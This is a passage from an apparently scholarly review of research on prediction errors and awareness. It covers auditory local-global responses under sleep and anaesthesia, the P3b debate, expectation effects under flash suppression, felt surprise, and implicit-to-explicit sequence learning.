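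The split is somewhat uncertain. In both laboratories the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers measured it when the overall response was strongest. They questioned participants only after the whole session, so they could tell who had worked out the rule but not which violations those people noticed. Those who missed the rule may simply have been less alert. Quirins and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two groups responded alike to local changes. But neither group's pupils responded to local changes, so this comparison could hardly have revealed a difference in alertness.

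The lack of any pupil response to local changes is puzzling. Alamia and colleagues found that pupils widened after improbable letters, even though people could not report the letters' probabilities, and a step from tone A to tone B is also an improbable transition. One difference is that the tones came more than six times as fast as the letters, which appeared once per second.

### The sleeping brain

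Strauss, Sitt and colleagues (2015), in *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep*, gave people the test during a morning nap after a short night. They recorded EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants heard vowels and were asked to press a button whenever they noticed a break in the global rule. In the lightest stage of sleep, they still pressed it occasionally and the P3b was still present, but the P3b disappeared as soon as they stopped responding.

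In people who are awake, the MEG response to a local change has an early phase before 100 milliseconds, a sharp peak at around 150, and a late phase after 200. A response survived in every stage of sleep the researchers analysed, but the middle peak faded as sleep deepened. Strauss and colleagues interpret this peak as the prediction error and attribute what remained to adaptation. They ran a second experiment with alternating sounds (aBaBa), in which a repetition is the unexpected event. The brain should respond more to the repetition if it is predicting, but more to the alternation if it is only adapting. They conclude that the sleeping brain still gets used to repeated sounds but no longer predicts them properly. If they are right, an unconscious person's response to a changed tone does not by itself show that her brain is still making predictions.

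Two of their results don't fit a complete loss of prediction. A classifier trained on recordings from sleepers could still distinguish changed from unchanged sequences at around 150 milliseconds, so the brain was registering the change then, though with a different pattern of activity than when awake. And when people had heard a set of sequences before falling asleep, violations of the global rule still produced a brief, early response in the second stage of sleep. Sequences introduced during sleep produced no such response. Perhaps sleepers cannot learn a new rule but keep a trace, for a time, of one they learned while awake.

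### Anaesthesia, and what a missing response means

Some patients with epilepsy have electrodes placed inside the skull to find the source of their seizures. These electrodes also locate brain responses far more precisely than sensors on the scalp. Nourski and Steinschneider, in *Auditory Predictive Coding across Awareness States under Anesthesia*, gave such patients the local-global test under the anaesthetic propofol. Even doses too low to make patients unresponsive suppressed the global response. The response to local changes was more resistant to the drug, but once patients stopped responding, it remained mainly in the auditory cortex.

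Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts on different receptors and produces a sleep-like state, to find out whether this result was specific to propofol (*Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*). The table shows how many recording sites in seven patients had a significant response, measured as a change in average voltage.

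| Region | Sites | Local change: awake, sedated, unresponsive | Global violation: awake, sedated, unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 131 | 89, 68, 55 | 33, 9, 0 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 190 | 52, 24, 3 | 68, 23, 0 |
| Hippocampus | 29 | 13, 2, 0 | 8, 1, 0 |

Five patients who took the test during a daytime nap showed much the same pattern. The researchers treated unresponsiveness as a sign of unconsciousness but acknowledge that some patients may have been dreaming.

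The global response also depended on whether people were doing the task. Under light sedation, only the four patients who were still detecting the rare sequences showed it. Of the five who later slept, the two who did badly at the task while awake had no global response even then. Nourski and Steinschneider therefore argue that a global response can indicate awareness, but its loss doesn't show that someone is unconscious. A conscious person may be thinking about something else or may not have understood the instructions. This matters most for patients who cannot speak, since doctors who took a missing response as proof of unconsciousness could give up on someone who is aware. Nourski and colleagues suggest that a better marker of unconsciousness might be local responses becoming confined to the auditory cortex.

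A global response indicates awareness only if unconscious people do not produce one. So far, the evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury mostly suggests that they do not.

Results from animals are less consistent. In a 2016 functional MRI study of macaques, Lynn Uhrig and colleagues found that propofol abolished the response to local changes, while the global response became progressively disorganised as the dose rose. Ketamine suppressed the global response completely. However, functional MRI tracks blood flow over seconds, so it can miss a brief response that an electrode would detect. In rats, recordings reproduced in the review *Automatic Sensory Predictions* show stronger responses to rare tones in both dreaming and non-dreaming sleep. Bohórquez, Malmierca and Hockley (2025), in *Do auditory deviants evoke cortical state changes under anaesthesia?*, found that rare sounds also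 produced an error response in five anaesthetised rats, followed by a longer, all-or-nothing response.

### Tones and words in the anaesthetised hippocampus

A response to sounds that persists under anaesthesia shows that the brain still registers something. If the response also changes as the sounds continue, the brain may be learning. Katlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, looked for such a change in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories of events.

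The patients were having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy, and propofol kept them unconscious. The surgeons first took out the outer part, which exposed the hippocampus. During a half-hour pause, they inserted a Neuropixels probe into tissue they were about to remove. The probe is a thin needle with hundreds of recording points that can pick up single neurons. Three patients heard tones one to three seconds apart for about ten minutes. Most were the same tone, and a few were a different one. Four patients heard podcasts.

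The researchers trained a classifier to use the brain activity on each trial to identify which tone had played, or whether it was the rare one. Chance accuracy was 50% for both. In the figures they gave the journal's referees, the classifier's median accuracy from single neurons was 65% for the tone's identity but only 51% for its rarity. With high-gamma activity, a fast electrical signal from the tissue around the probe, the figures were 72% and 53%. One referee objected to the claim that hippocampal neurons "could reliably detect oddball tones" and proposed that they "retained some detection", the wording used in the published abstract. Another understood from the researchers' reply that the effect was significant in only one of two patients when each was considered separately.

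The effect's growth over the ten minutes is more striking than its size. The classifier became better at recognising rare tones and worse at telling the two tones apart. Sameer Sheth, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that the rare tone "wasn't decodable in the first few minutes". Katlowitz and colleagues suggest that the neurons came to represent what was notable about the tone at the expense of information about the tone itself. An artificial network they trained only to discriminate tones also became sensitive to rare ones. Simple training can therefore produce this sensitivity, although this doesn't establish that the hippocampus acquires it in the same way.

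The first version of the paper had "learning" in its title. The referees pointed out other reasons the response could have grown. The depth of anaesthesia may have drifted, or the probe may have lost some neurons and picked up others. One referee added that a listener can grasp the structure of such a sequence almost as soon as they hear the first rare tone, so learning it should not obviously take ten minutes. The researchers answered that adaptation happens too quickly to explain such a slow change. The referee replied that this was known for sensory areas but not for the hippocampus, and that adaptation might explain the declining accuracy on tone identity while being unrelated to the small rise for rare tones. The researchers replaced "learning" with "plasticity". The referee thought this did not solve the problem, but the referees were satisfied after further revisions.

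The response changed over time in patients who presumably noticed nothing. Learning may explain this, but "plasticity" is the safer word, because the surgeons removed the tissue soon afterwards and nobody could test whether the change would have lasted or affected the patients' later behaviour. The researchers suggest that anaesthesia may spare the initial processing of sounds but disrupt consolidation, the process that makes memories last. One referee considered this an interesting hypothesis that went beyond the data.

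The tone experiment is compatible with the loss of the global response under anaesthesia. A rare tone among common ones resembles AAAAB in a block of AAAAA, because it is unusual overall and also differs from the sounds just before it. The experiment had no equivalent of the rare AAAAA. Its results are harder to reconcile with those from dexmedetomidine, under which all 13 hippocampal sites that had responded to local changes stopped responding to them. The drugs and sounds differed, but the method may matter more, because a classifier that pools hundreds of neurons can detect a faint signal that a much larger electrode averages away.

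In the podcast experiment, neurons carried information about the meaning and grammatical class of words. The researchers found the recordings broadly similar to those of ten awake patients who had heard the same podcasts. The neurons' activity also carried information about words that the speaker had not yet said, which the researchers describe as prediction. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* quotes Sheth as saying that anaesthetised patients' brains "continue to analyze the world around them".

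The evidence for analysis is better than the evidence for prediction. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so activity that reflects the current word also carries information about the next one, even if the brain isn't anticipating anything. One referee suggested that nouns might tend to come before longer pauses than verbs do, a difference that a classifier could use without any information about meaning. Another was troubled by the claim that upcoming words were easier to decode under anaesthesia than in awake patients, which would be odd if the neurons were predicting. The same referee asked whether the effect depended on how likely each word was in its context. This question is crucial for the study of surprise because a neuron that anticipates the next word is making a prediction, but an error signal would have to grow when an unlikely word arrives.

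### The dispute over the P3b

In most versions of the local-global test, people count the violations or press a button when they hear one. The P3b might therefore reflect doing this task rather than noticing the violation. That would explain why it is absent in people who are distracted, asleep or anaesthetised, since none of them are doing the task.

*Isolating Neural Signatures of Conscious Speech Perception* describes an experiment that separated awareness of speech from its relevance to a task. It used sine-wave speech, a recording reduced to a few whistling tones, which most people hear as noise until they learn that it is speech and begin to hear the words. The researchers compared responses to identical sounds when listeners heard them as noise, heard them as speech while doing an unrelated task, or heard them as speech that they needed for their task. A negative wave between about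 200 and 300 milliseconds accompanied hearing speech, whether or not the speech mattered to the task. The P3b grew only when people both heard speech and needed it for the task. The researchers conclude that the earlier negative responses are the most likely correlates of conscious perception.

This is strong evidence against treating the P3b as necessary for conscious perception, but weaker evidence about noticing a violation. A person can hear a word without thinking about it, but to notice that a sequence broke a rule, she has to compare it with what she remembers, and the P3b may partly reflect that comparison. Listeners who had no task but could describe the global rule showed a pupil response to violations, which suggests that the response does not require counting, although some may have been keeping track out of interest.

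Stanislas Dehaene, who helped design the local-global test, defends global workspace theory, according to which a stimulus becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) cited recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that watched ten pictures a second without having to report anything. Researchers could tell from the activity of groups of neurons which of 10 to 15 pictures the monkey was seeing. The late amplification that the theory associates with consciousness still occurred, but it was much shorter. On this account, the long P3b seen in ordinary experiments combines brief conscious access with whatever the person then does with the information, and only the second part disappears when there is no task.

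The reply saves the theory but weakens the P3b as a marker of awareness. If conscious access can be that brief, scalp electrodes may miss it, so a missing P3b is little evidence that someone was unaware. A late, all-or-nothing response isn't enough by itself to show awareness either, since the anaesthetised rats had one. Monkeys also cannot report what they saw, so the recordings show that the prefrontal cortex had the information, but not that the animals were conscious of each picture.

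Dehaene (2026) returned to an experiment that he and Mariano Sigman published in 2008. People compared numbers on a screen, responding with one hand, and judged the pitch of a tone with the other. The tone came 0 to 1,200 milliseconds after the number. When the two tasks competed, the P3b to the second stimulus was delayed. This links the P3b to a stage that can handle only one thing at a time, as the theory expects of conscious access. But Dehaene describes the waiting stimulus as visible, only not immediately processed. The recording would be the same whether people are already conscious of the stimulus while it waits, in which case the P3b comes too late to be the moment of awareness, or become conscious of it only when its turn comes, in which case the delay in the P3b is a delay in awareness.

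## Are unexpected events seen sooner, and does felt surprise grow with the error?

Brain recordings have not established when a stimulus becomes conscious, but psychologists can slow the process enough for people to time it themselves. They hide a picture from awareness, gradually strengthen it, and ask viewers to press a key when they see it. If prediction errors make a stimulus reach awareness faster, people should see unexpected pictures sooner than expected ones.

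### Breaking through a flickering pattern

The usual method is continuous flash suppression, a variant of binocular rivalry. Mirrors or prisms present a different image to each eye. One eye receives a patchwork of shapes that changes several times a second, and the other receives a still picture, such as a face. The patchwork dominates, so the viewer sees only that at first. The experimenter then fades in the face, and often fades out the patchwork, until the viewer sees the face a few seconds later.

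Pinto, van Gaal and colleagues (2015) used this method to compare three views in *Expectations accelerate entry of visual stimuli into awareness*. If perception works independently of what people believe, expectations should make no difference. If an image becomes conscious when the brain confirms a prediction, expected images should break through first. If an image becomes conscious when it contradicts a prediction, unexpected images should break through first.

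In the first experiment, 38 people saw the word "face", "house" or "neutral" before each trial. After "face", a face appeared on 74% of trials, a house on 10% and no picture on the rest. People pressed the space bar as soon as they saw any picture, and they responded faster to expected pictures than to unexpected ones. Every picture required the same key, so they could not have gained time by preparing the right response. In a second experiment, people had to recognise the picture before responding, pressing one key for a face or house and another for anything else. They again responded faster to expected pictures.

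The word "face" might help people see a face simply because the two go together in everyday life. To test this, the researchers gave one group words that predicted the picture, a second group arbitrary symbols that predicted it, and a third group words that predicted nothing. The first two groups saw expected pictures sooner than unexpected ones, but the uninformative words had no significant effect overall. The advantage was reliably larger with predictive words than with uninformative words. The advantage with symbols did not differ reliably from either.

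The uninformative words did help during the first block of 30 trials. People may start out relying on the everyday association and drop it when it proves useless. *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* (Panichello, Cheung and Bar, 2013) describes an earlier result that this could explain, in which the word "pepper" broke through suppression sooner after the word "salt". According to Pinto and colleagues, that experiment had only 80 trials.

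In the fourth experiment, the advantage disappeared when people saw the pictures at full strength without the patchwork. The researchers conclude that expectations speed up awareness only when the input is ambiguous. They acknowledge that people may already respond to a clear picture as fast as they can, which would leave no room for an advantage.

A more serious difficulty is that pictures can break through in parts. A viewer who expects a face may press the key when she glimpses a curve that could be a cheek, while a viewer who expects a house waits for more. Pinto and colleagues checked for such a bias on trials without a picture, and found no more false alarms after a predictive cue than after a neutral one. That check would detect a general tendency to press the key too readily, but not a tendency to accept fragments of the expected picture too readily, because trials without a picture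 contain no fragments.

Experiments using other methods also found that people tend to see what they expect. *Dynamic Interactions between Top-Down Expectations and Conscious Awareness* describes experiments on the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets that appear close together in a rapid stream. Participants were more likely to see a stimulus when they correctly expected it. In a rivalry experiment described by Panichello and colleagues, people first watched a striped pattern rotate in steps. When each eye was then shown a different pattern, they tended to see the one that continued the rotation.

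Some experiments have found the opposite. In work that Pinto and colleagues discuss, a picture of someone putting a chessboard in an oven broke through sooner than one of someone putting in a plate of cookies. However, the two objects differ in shape and detail, and even small visual differences can change how well the patchwork hides a picture. Pinto and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same pictures as expected and unexpected stimuli. Their results are therefore better evidence about expectation, though the expectations came from arbitrary laboratory cues and not from what people know about the world.

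### Unexpected threats

Seeing an unexpected danger quickly might be useful, even if most unexpected things are less urgent. *Surprising Threats Accelerate Conscious Perception* (McFadyen, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do this, using neutral and fearful faces under flash suppression. In each block of trials, 83% of the faces had one expression, which made the other unexpected. People judged whether each face was rotated slightly clockwise or anticlockwise, so the answer did not depend on the expression.

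In the first experiment, 31 people responded 115 milliseconds more slowly to neutral faces when they were unexpected. They responded 13 milliseconds faster to fearful faces when they were unexpected, but this difference was not significant. In the second experiment, 32 people responded 21 milliseconds more slowly to unexpected neutral faces, which was not significant, and 31 milliseconds faster to unexpected fearful faces, which was significant.

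The evidence that people notice surprising threats sooner is weak. When McFadyen and colleagues pooled the experiments, the Bayes factor for an effect of expectation on fearful faces was 0.79. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and a value near 1 favours neither. More anxious people tended to respond faster to fearful faces when the faces were unexpected, while less anxious people tended to respond faster when they were expected. The researchers conclude that anxious people prioritise unexpected threats.

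The design allows a simpler explanation than expectation. Unexpected fearful faces appeared in mostly neutral blocks and expected ones in mostly fearful blocks, while the reverse was true for neutral faces. In the second experiment, people responded more slowly in mostly fearful blocks to both neutral faces (by 21 milliseconds) and fearful ones (by 31). A long run of fearful faces may slow people down, especially if they are anxious.

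McFadyen and colleagues also used a model that divides response time into the time spent weighing evidence for a decision and "non-decision time", which covers everything else, including early perception and pressing the key. Only 39 people had made enough mistakes for this analysis. Their non-decision time was shorter for expected faces than for unexpected ones, and this difference did not vary reliably with the facial expression. This result fits a general advantage for expected stimuli better than a special advantage for surprising threats.

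### Seeing the unexpected more precisely

Unexpected events can have an advantage when they are easy to see. In *Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception*, Rideaux, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people a series of striped patterns, each for a quarter of a second. On half of the trials, the stripes turned by 30 degrees from one pattern to the next. On the other half, their orientations were random. The last pattern's orientation was always random. People quickly indicated whether it leaned clockwise or anticlockwise from vertical, then turned a bar to match its angle, with no time limit.

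Participants were faster and more precise after an orderly series than after a random one, even though the last pattern usually broke the order. Within the orderly series, they did best when the last pattern was at least 45 degrees away from the expected orientation and worst when it matched. Large violations also widened their pupils between about 0.6 and 1.1 seconds after the pattern appeared.

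A break in the order may have helped for a reason unrelated to prediction error. The number of patterns varied, so people did not know which one they had to judge until it had disappeared and a response bar appeared. They could have guessed sooner from a sudden change of direction. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the patterns moved around the screen and any pattern that reached a marked place was always the last. The advantage for unexpected orientations remained at the marked place, although only ten people took part.

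Every pattern in these experiments was visible, so the results are about how quickly and precisely people report what they see, not how soon they become aware of it. But they show that perception doesn't always favor expected stimuli.

### The perceptual prediction paradox

In *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*, Press, Kok and Yon trace such conflicts to two demands on perception. Perception has to be accurate, and expectations help when the evidence is poor. Someone waving in a dark corridor at work is more likely to be a colleague than an old school friend, so a brain that leans towards "colleague" will usually be right. Perception also has to be informative. A person who picks up a cup learns little from feeling it touch her fingers as expected, but she needs to know at once if it slips.

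According to Bayesian theories, the brain strengthens its response to what it expects, whereas according to cancellation theories, it suppresses that response to leave room for new information. Researchers have used cancellation to explain why people can't tickle themselves. Both kinds of theory have evidence in their favour, which is a paradox because the brain can't make the same expected event both more and less prominent at once.

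Press and colleagues propose that perception first leans towards what is likely, perhaps even before an event occurs. If the event turns out to be highly surprising, they suggest, a later process boosts the brain's response to it so that the person can check what happened and learn from it.

They use "surprising" to mean high in Bayesian surprise, applied here to beliefs about what is in front of the viewer rather than beliefs about how the world works. Bayesian surprise depends on how clearly she sees the event. Suppose she gives a left tilt a 25% chance. If a faint glimpse raises this to only 50%, the Bayesian surprise is small. If a clear view raises it to 99%, the Bayesian surprise is many times larger. The later process should therefore seldom begin while a picture is still emerging through a flickering patchwork, but should begin readily when an unexpected striped pattern is in full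 view. This would reconcile the results of Pinto and colleagues with those of Rideaux and colleagues.

Some direct evidence suggests that perception favors expected events at first and unexpected events later. In an earlier experiment by Yon and Press, people perceived expected events as more intense 50 milliseconds after they appeared, but unexpected events as more intense by 200 milliseconds. An EEG study of one-year-olds found a similar but slower change.

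The proposal is plausible but hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how much surprise is needed to start the later process. A researcher can therefore attribute an advantage for expected events to too little surprise, and an advantage for unexpected ones to enough of it. Press and colleagues acknowledge that the theory makes no clear prediction for moderate surprise when the measurement is too slow to separate the two stages. They also note that most experiments can't distinguish what people perceive from what they remember or decide to report. The flash-suppression and striped-pattern experiments differ in much more than visibility, so a good test would be to show people the same unexpected picture at several strengths and check whether its disadvantage turns into an advantage.

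The best current evidence suggests that a prediction error does not make people aware of a hard-to-see stimulus sooner, and may even delay awareness. But people can see an unexpected stimulus late and still notice that it violated their expectations. Someone who expects a face may take longer to see a house, then be surprised as soon as she sees it. The suppression experiments recorded when people saw the picture, not whether it surprised them.

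### Comparing ratings with calculated errors

In three online experiments from 2026, researchers asked people what they found likely or surprising, to test whether this explained their performance better than the actual statistics of the task did.

In the first experiment, 68 people each completed 400 trials. On each trial, they pressed one of four keys, saw a circle, triangle, square or hexagon, and identified the shape as quickly and accurately as they could. The chance that a particular shape would follow a particular key ranged from 2% to 71%. At the end, the participants estimated how often each shape had followed each key.

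The second experiment used two tones and tilted stripes, with the same 75% and 25% odds as in the worked example. On each of 400 trials, 35 people judged the tilt and then moved a slider to show how much they had expected it. In the third experiment, another 35 people did the same task but rated how surprised they were.

To estimate how large the prediction error should have been on each trial, the researchers applied the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the sequence each person had seen, starting with no expectation and updating it after every tilt. For each sequence, they tried 1,000 learning rates and kept the one that gave the smallest average squared error. They did not use the person's answers or ratings to choose it.

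Felt surprise grew with the calculated error. For each standard deviation increase in the error, surprise ratings rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 9 to 18). The ratings also contained information that the error did not. The researchers showed this by comparing three statistical models of people's speed and accuracy. The first used only the objective structure of the task, meaning the true probabilities in the first experiment and the Rescorla-Wagner values in the other two. The second used only the ratings, and the third used both.

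They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra terms. The table shows the difference between each model's score and that of the best model, which is therefore listed as 0. By convention, a difference of less than 2 is negligible and one of more than 10 is strong evidence for the better model.

| Experiment and measure | Objective structure only | Ratings only | Both |
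|---|---|---|---|
| 1: speed | 5.0 | 19.6 | 0 |
| 1: accuracy | 2.4 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2: speed | 23.9 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2: accuracy | 17.7 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 3: speed | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3: accuracy | 20.8 | 0 | 7.2 |

People were slower when an outcome was improbable and also when they rated it improbable, unexpected or surprising. Each had its own effect on speed in every experiment, although in the third, the model with both was hardly better than the model with ratings alone. Ratings alone best explained accuracy. The margin was small in the first experiment, where the true probabilities still had a significant effect in the model with both. In the other two experiments, the calculated values had no significant effect on accuracy once the model included the ratings.

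The researchers suggest that some effects scientists usually attribute to prediction errors, including the updating of an internal model, may depend partly on experiencing something as unexpected. They claim that where people can report their expectations, those reports may matter more than earlier studies assumed, though they do not deny that people can learn regularities they cannot report.

### What the ratings may be measuring

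The strong results for accuracy come from the two experiments in which people rated their surprise after every response. In these experiments, a mistake could cause surprise rather than result from it. Suppose a tone usually precedes a right tilt. Someone who mistakes a right tilt for a left one would press the wrong key and report surprise. The opposite mistake, taking a rare tilt for the usual one, would produce a low surprise rating. But usual tilts were three times as common and, going by the reported error rates, accounted for nearly two-thirds of all mistakes. Misperception alone could therefore link high surprise to low accuracy. The first experiment largely avoids this problem because people gave their estimates only at the end, and its ratings had only a small advantage.

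The data are also correlational. A lapse in attention could by itself make a person respond slowly, make a mistake and feel surprised by the tilt. To find out whether felt surprise affects performance, an experimenter would have to change how surprised people feel without changing the odds.

The choice of learning model matters too. The Rescorla-Wagner values describe a learner who adapts well to the sequence, but a participant might learn more slowly, forget, or give too much weight to the last few trials. Her brain's prediction errors would then differ from the calculated ones, and her ratings could explain her performance better simply because they reflect her own expectations. The researchers acknowledge that other models might describe the task better, but point out that the first experiment used the true probabilities and led to the same conclusion. This only partly answers the objection,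 because a participant's brain may not have learned the true probabilities either. The experiments show that ratings help explain performance beyond the statistics of the task, but not that they help beyond the errors in the participant's brain. That would be easier to test in an artificial agent, whose errors a researcher can read directly.

Even a perfect measure of the brain's errors might not match people's ratings of surprise. As the pupil studies showed, people may never report some of their responses to violations. A person can also know that an event is improbable and yet not find it surprising.

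### Improbable but easy to explain

Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, found that people can judge an event about equally likely in two situations but expect to be much more surprised by it in one of them. They told students either that it rains one day a week somewhere or that an area of high pressure would bring clear, sunny conditions over the next few days. The students then judged how likely rain was the following day and how surprised they would be if it came. They gave rain almost the same chance in both cases, 15% and 16%, or 2.7 and 2.6 bits of surprisal. But on a seven-point scale, they rated rain as far less surprising in the first case (2.6) than in the second (5.2).

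For this comparison, the researchers excluded the 23 of the 84 students who had put the chance of rain above 20% in the place where it rains one day a week. The exclusion is defensible because the correct answer is about 14%, but the result therefore applies only to people who reason well about probabilities.

Maguire and colleagues argue that people are surprised when they struggle to fit an event into their picture of the situation. A rainy day is easy to fit in if they think it rains once a week, but harder if they think the weather is settled and sunny. Foster and Keane developed this idea further in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, which treats felt surprise as a metacognitive judgement, a rough sense of how much mental work it takes to explain what happened.

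In one of Foster and Keane's stories, Bob has wanted to quit his job for months and marches into his boss's office in a rage, then hugs his boss. Most readers have no ready explanation for the hug, but it made more sense when the story added that Bob had been offered a promotion. Across eight such stories, 40 students gave an average surprise rating of 2.9 out of 7 when the story included a hint like this and 4.4 when it did not. They also took about a second longer to rate outcomes that were hard to explain, such as the hug, than more familiar ones, such as a lost wallet.

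This fits the theory, but a good explanation usually also makes an event more probable. Bob is more likely to hug his boss if he has just heard about a promotion. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of story, surprise had a moderate negative correlation (−0.52) with how probable people judged the outcome to be. Foster and Keane reply that people made these judgements after learning the outcome, so they may have judged an event less probable because it was hard to explain. The stories alone are therefore not enough to settle the question. The weather experiment is better evidence against a simple link between surprise and probability because the judged probabilities were nearly equal.

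Surprise may instead depend on the contrast between what happened and what seemed most likely. Maguire and colleagues describe an experiment by Teigen and Keren about a runner called Erik. People gave him a 37% chance of winning if he was second behind a clear leader and a 14% chance if he was in a large pack. Yet they said a win from second place would surprise them slightly more (4.2 against 4.0 out of 5), presumably because they expected the leader to win. The weather result fits this too, since rain contrasts with a forecast of sunshine. But when Maguire and colleagues measured the contrast directly in a set of stories, it did not reliably predict how surprised people were.

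Bayesian surprise could also explain the weather result without assuming that people sense mental effort. One wet day gives people little reason to doubt that it rains once a week, but good reason to doubt a forecast of clear skies. Surprisal is almost the same in both cases, but beliefs shift more in the second. To separate this explanation from Foster and Keane's, researchers would need events that change people's beliefs equally but differ in how hard they are to explain.

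Experiments with the tones and stripes could test the same ideas. Once people have learned that a quarter of the tilts go the other way, a rare tilt is still unlikely on any one trial, but it should be easy to explain and change their beliefs little. If felt surprise depends on changes in belief or on the difficulty of explaining the event, surprise ratings for rare tilts should fall with practice, even though the Rescorla-Wagner error stays large. Experimenters could also give some participants a ready explanation for the rare tilts without changing how often they occur. If those participants felt less surprised than the others but were just as slow and made just as many mistakes, the feeling would probably not be what affects performance.

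## Do unexpected events turn unconscious learning into conscious knowledge?

Some people learn a pattern before they can report it. Psychologists study the change from one state to the other mainly with the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987. In the usual version, an asterisk appears at one of four places on a screen, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as she can. She does this for hundreds of trials without being told that the positions follow a repeating sequence.

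People get faster with practice, partly because they get used to the keys. Experimenters isolate what people have learned about the sequence by temporarily replacing it with random positions. People slow down, then speed up again when the sequence returns. Yet most cannot say what the sequence was, and some never notice that there was one, though a few can recite it.

Experimenters usually identify these few in one of three ways. They may ask people to report the sequence. They may have people predict the next key and bet a small or large sum on being right, using the bets as confidence ratings. Or they may ask people to produce the sequence and then to avoid producing it, since people who can't keep it out of their answers have learned something they don't control.

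### Two accounts of the people who find out

Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez proposed what I will call the strengthening account in 2002.

On this account, a memory of the sequence starts out weak. With every repetition it becomes stronger, lasts longer and overlaps less with other memories. Once it has improved enough, the person can report it, so one learning process produces both unconscious and conscious knowledge. Cleeremans later added a second network that learns to detect when the first is right, so that the person gradually goes from guessing to being aware that she knows the sequence.

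Peter Frensch, Hilde Haider and colleagues proposed the Unexpected Event Hypothesis in 2003. They think implicit knowledge never becomes conscious, however strong it gets, and that people who can report a sequence have learned it a second time. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) describes how this second learning might happen.

Suppose that the fourth key always follows the sixth. After many repetitions, the participant's finger starts moving to the fourth key before the asterisk appears there. She expected to be reacting to the screen, so a process that monitors her performance against her expectations detects a mismatch. She wonders why she is so fast and deliberately searches for a reason. If she suspects a pattern, she watches for one, finds it and stores it as new, reportable knowledge. But she may settle on another explanation,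 such as a lapse of attention, and stop searching. Her implicit knowledge can start the search, but she can't access that knowledge while searching and has to rely on what she can see and feel.

The accounts make different predictions when practice and surprise come apart.

| Comparison | Strengthening account | Unexpected Event Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal practice, but one group has more unexpected changes in performance | Equal reportable knowledge | More in the group with unexpected changes |
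| A switch to a new sequence, compared with continued practice on the old one | Less knowledge of the new sequence | Possibly more, if people notice the change in their performance |
| The same odd performance, with or without a ready explanation for it | No difference | Less knowledge when people have an explanation |

A simple correlation between learning and awareness cannot show whether the strengthening account or its rival is right. In the study *Implication of explicit knowledge and subjective evaluation in procedural perceptual-motor learning*, people with more explicit knowledge of a sequence also learned it better. Both accounts predict this. On the rival account, people who learn more have more to notice because their performance changes more. Explicit knowledge could also have improved the learning.

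### Interrupting the sequence

Rünger and Frensch tested the hypothesis in 2008 by disrupting people's performance. After some training, they switched participants to a different sequence, to random positions, or to doing a second task at the same time. Only the switch to a different sequence led more people to acquire reportable knowledge. They concluded that an interruption helps only if it leaves people able to search. A second task takes up the attention that a search needs, and random positions contain no sequence to find.

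This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Esser and colleagues suggest that a large violation, such as replacing a practised sequence with random material, should prompt a search. If such a violation produces no knowledge, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the search failed. To rule this out, an experimenter would need separate evidence that people had searched.

In *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012) varied both practice and surprise in one experiment with 252 people. Participants matched colours using six keys, and the correct keys followed a six-step sequence for some or all of the 480 trials. In two groups, the researchers also shortened the pause between trials from 400 to 200 milliseconds for three trials at a time, to make people feel unexpectedly quick.

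| First 300 trials | Last 180 trials | People | Able to report the final sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Sequence | 59 | 20.3% |
| Random | Sequence, some short pauses | 37 | 21.6% |
| Sequence | Same sequence | 56 | 30.4% |
| Sequence | Same sequence, some short pauses | 56 | 35.7% |
| Sequence | New sequence | 44 | 38.6% |

People who practised one sequence throughout were more likely to report it than people who started with random trials (p = 0.05, combining the groups with and without short pauses). This fits the strengthening account, although they also had more time for a search to succeed. The group that switched sequences fits the account less well. Both this group and the people who started with random trials had only 180 trials with the sequence they had to report, but the group that switched reported it almost twice as often.

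Part of this advantage came from people who had already discovered the first sequence. All of them later reported the new one, presumably because they knew there was something to look for. Schwager and colleagues therefore removed everyone who seemed to have found a sequence in the first 300 trials. Judging by their test statistics, 9 of the 36 remaining people whose sequence switched found the new one, compared with 5 of the 44 whose sequence continued and who could still find the old one. The difference goes against the strengthening account, but it just missed significance even in a one-tailed test (p = 0.055).

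The short pauses had no reliable effect, which doesn't fit the Unexpected Event Hypothesis. But the pauses may not have been surprising enough. In a pilot experiment, people said the pace had been faster than usual after 51% of the runs with short pauses, but also after 32% of comparable trials at the normal pace.

Haider and Frensch manipulated surprise more directly. In their 2009 study, the computer generated premature responses, and more people acquired reportable knowledge. In their 2005 experiment, premature responses did not help when people had a simpler explanation for them, such as lapses of attention. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because nothing in the strengthening account implies that an explanation should matter.

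### Runs of fluent trials

In *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task*, Esser and Haider (2017) tried to vary what people felt during the task while giving both groups equal practice. About half of the trials followed a six-step sequence and the rest were random. One group did the sequenced and random trials in alternating blocks, so that the task might feel easy for a while and then harder. The other group did them mixed together.

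In the first experiment, with 120 students and blocks of 22 trials, both groups predicted the next key better than chance. Neither group bet more on its correct predictions than on its incorrect ones, so their knowledge seemed implicit. The groups did not differ reliably in their predictions or in how much they slowed down when a test switched from regular to random trials. In the second experiment, students compared short regular and random runs and said which felt more fluent. Students trained with blocks chose the regular run more often than those trained with mixed trials.

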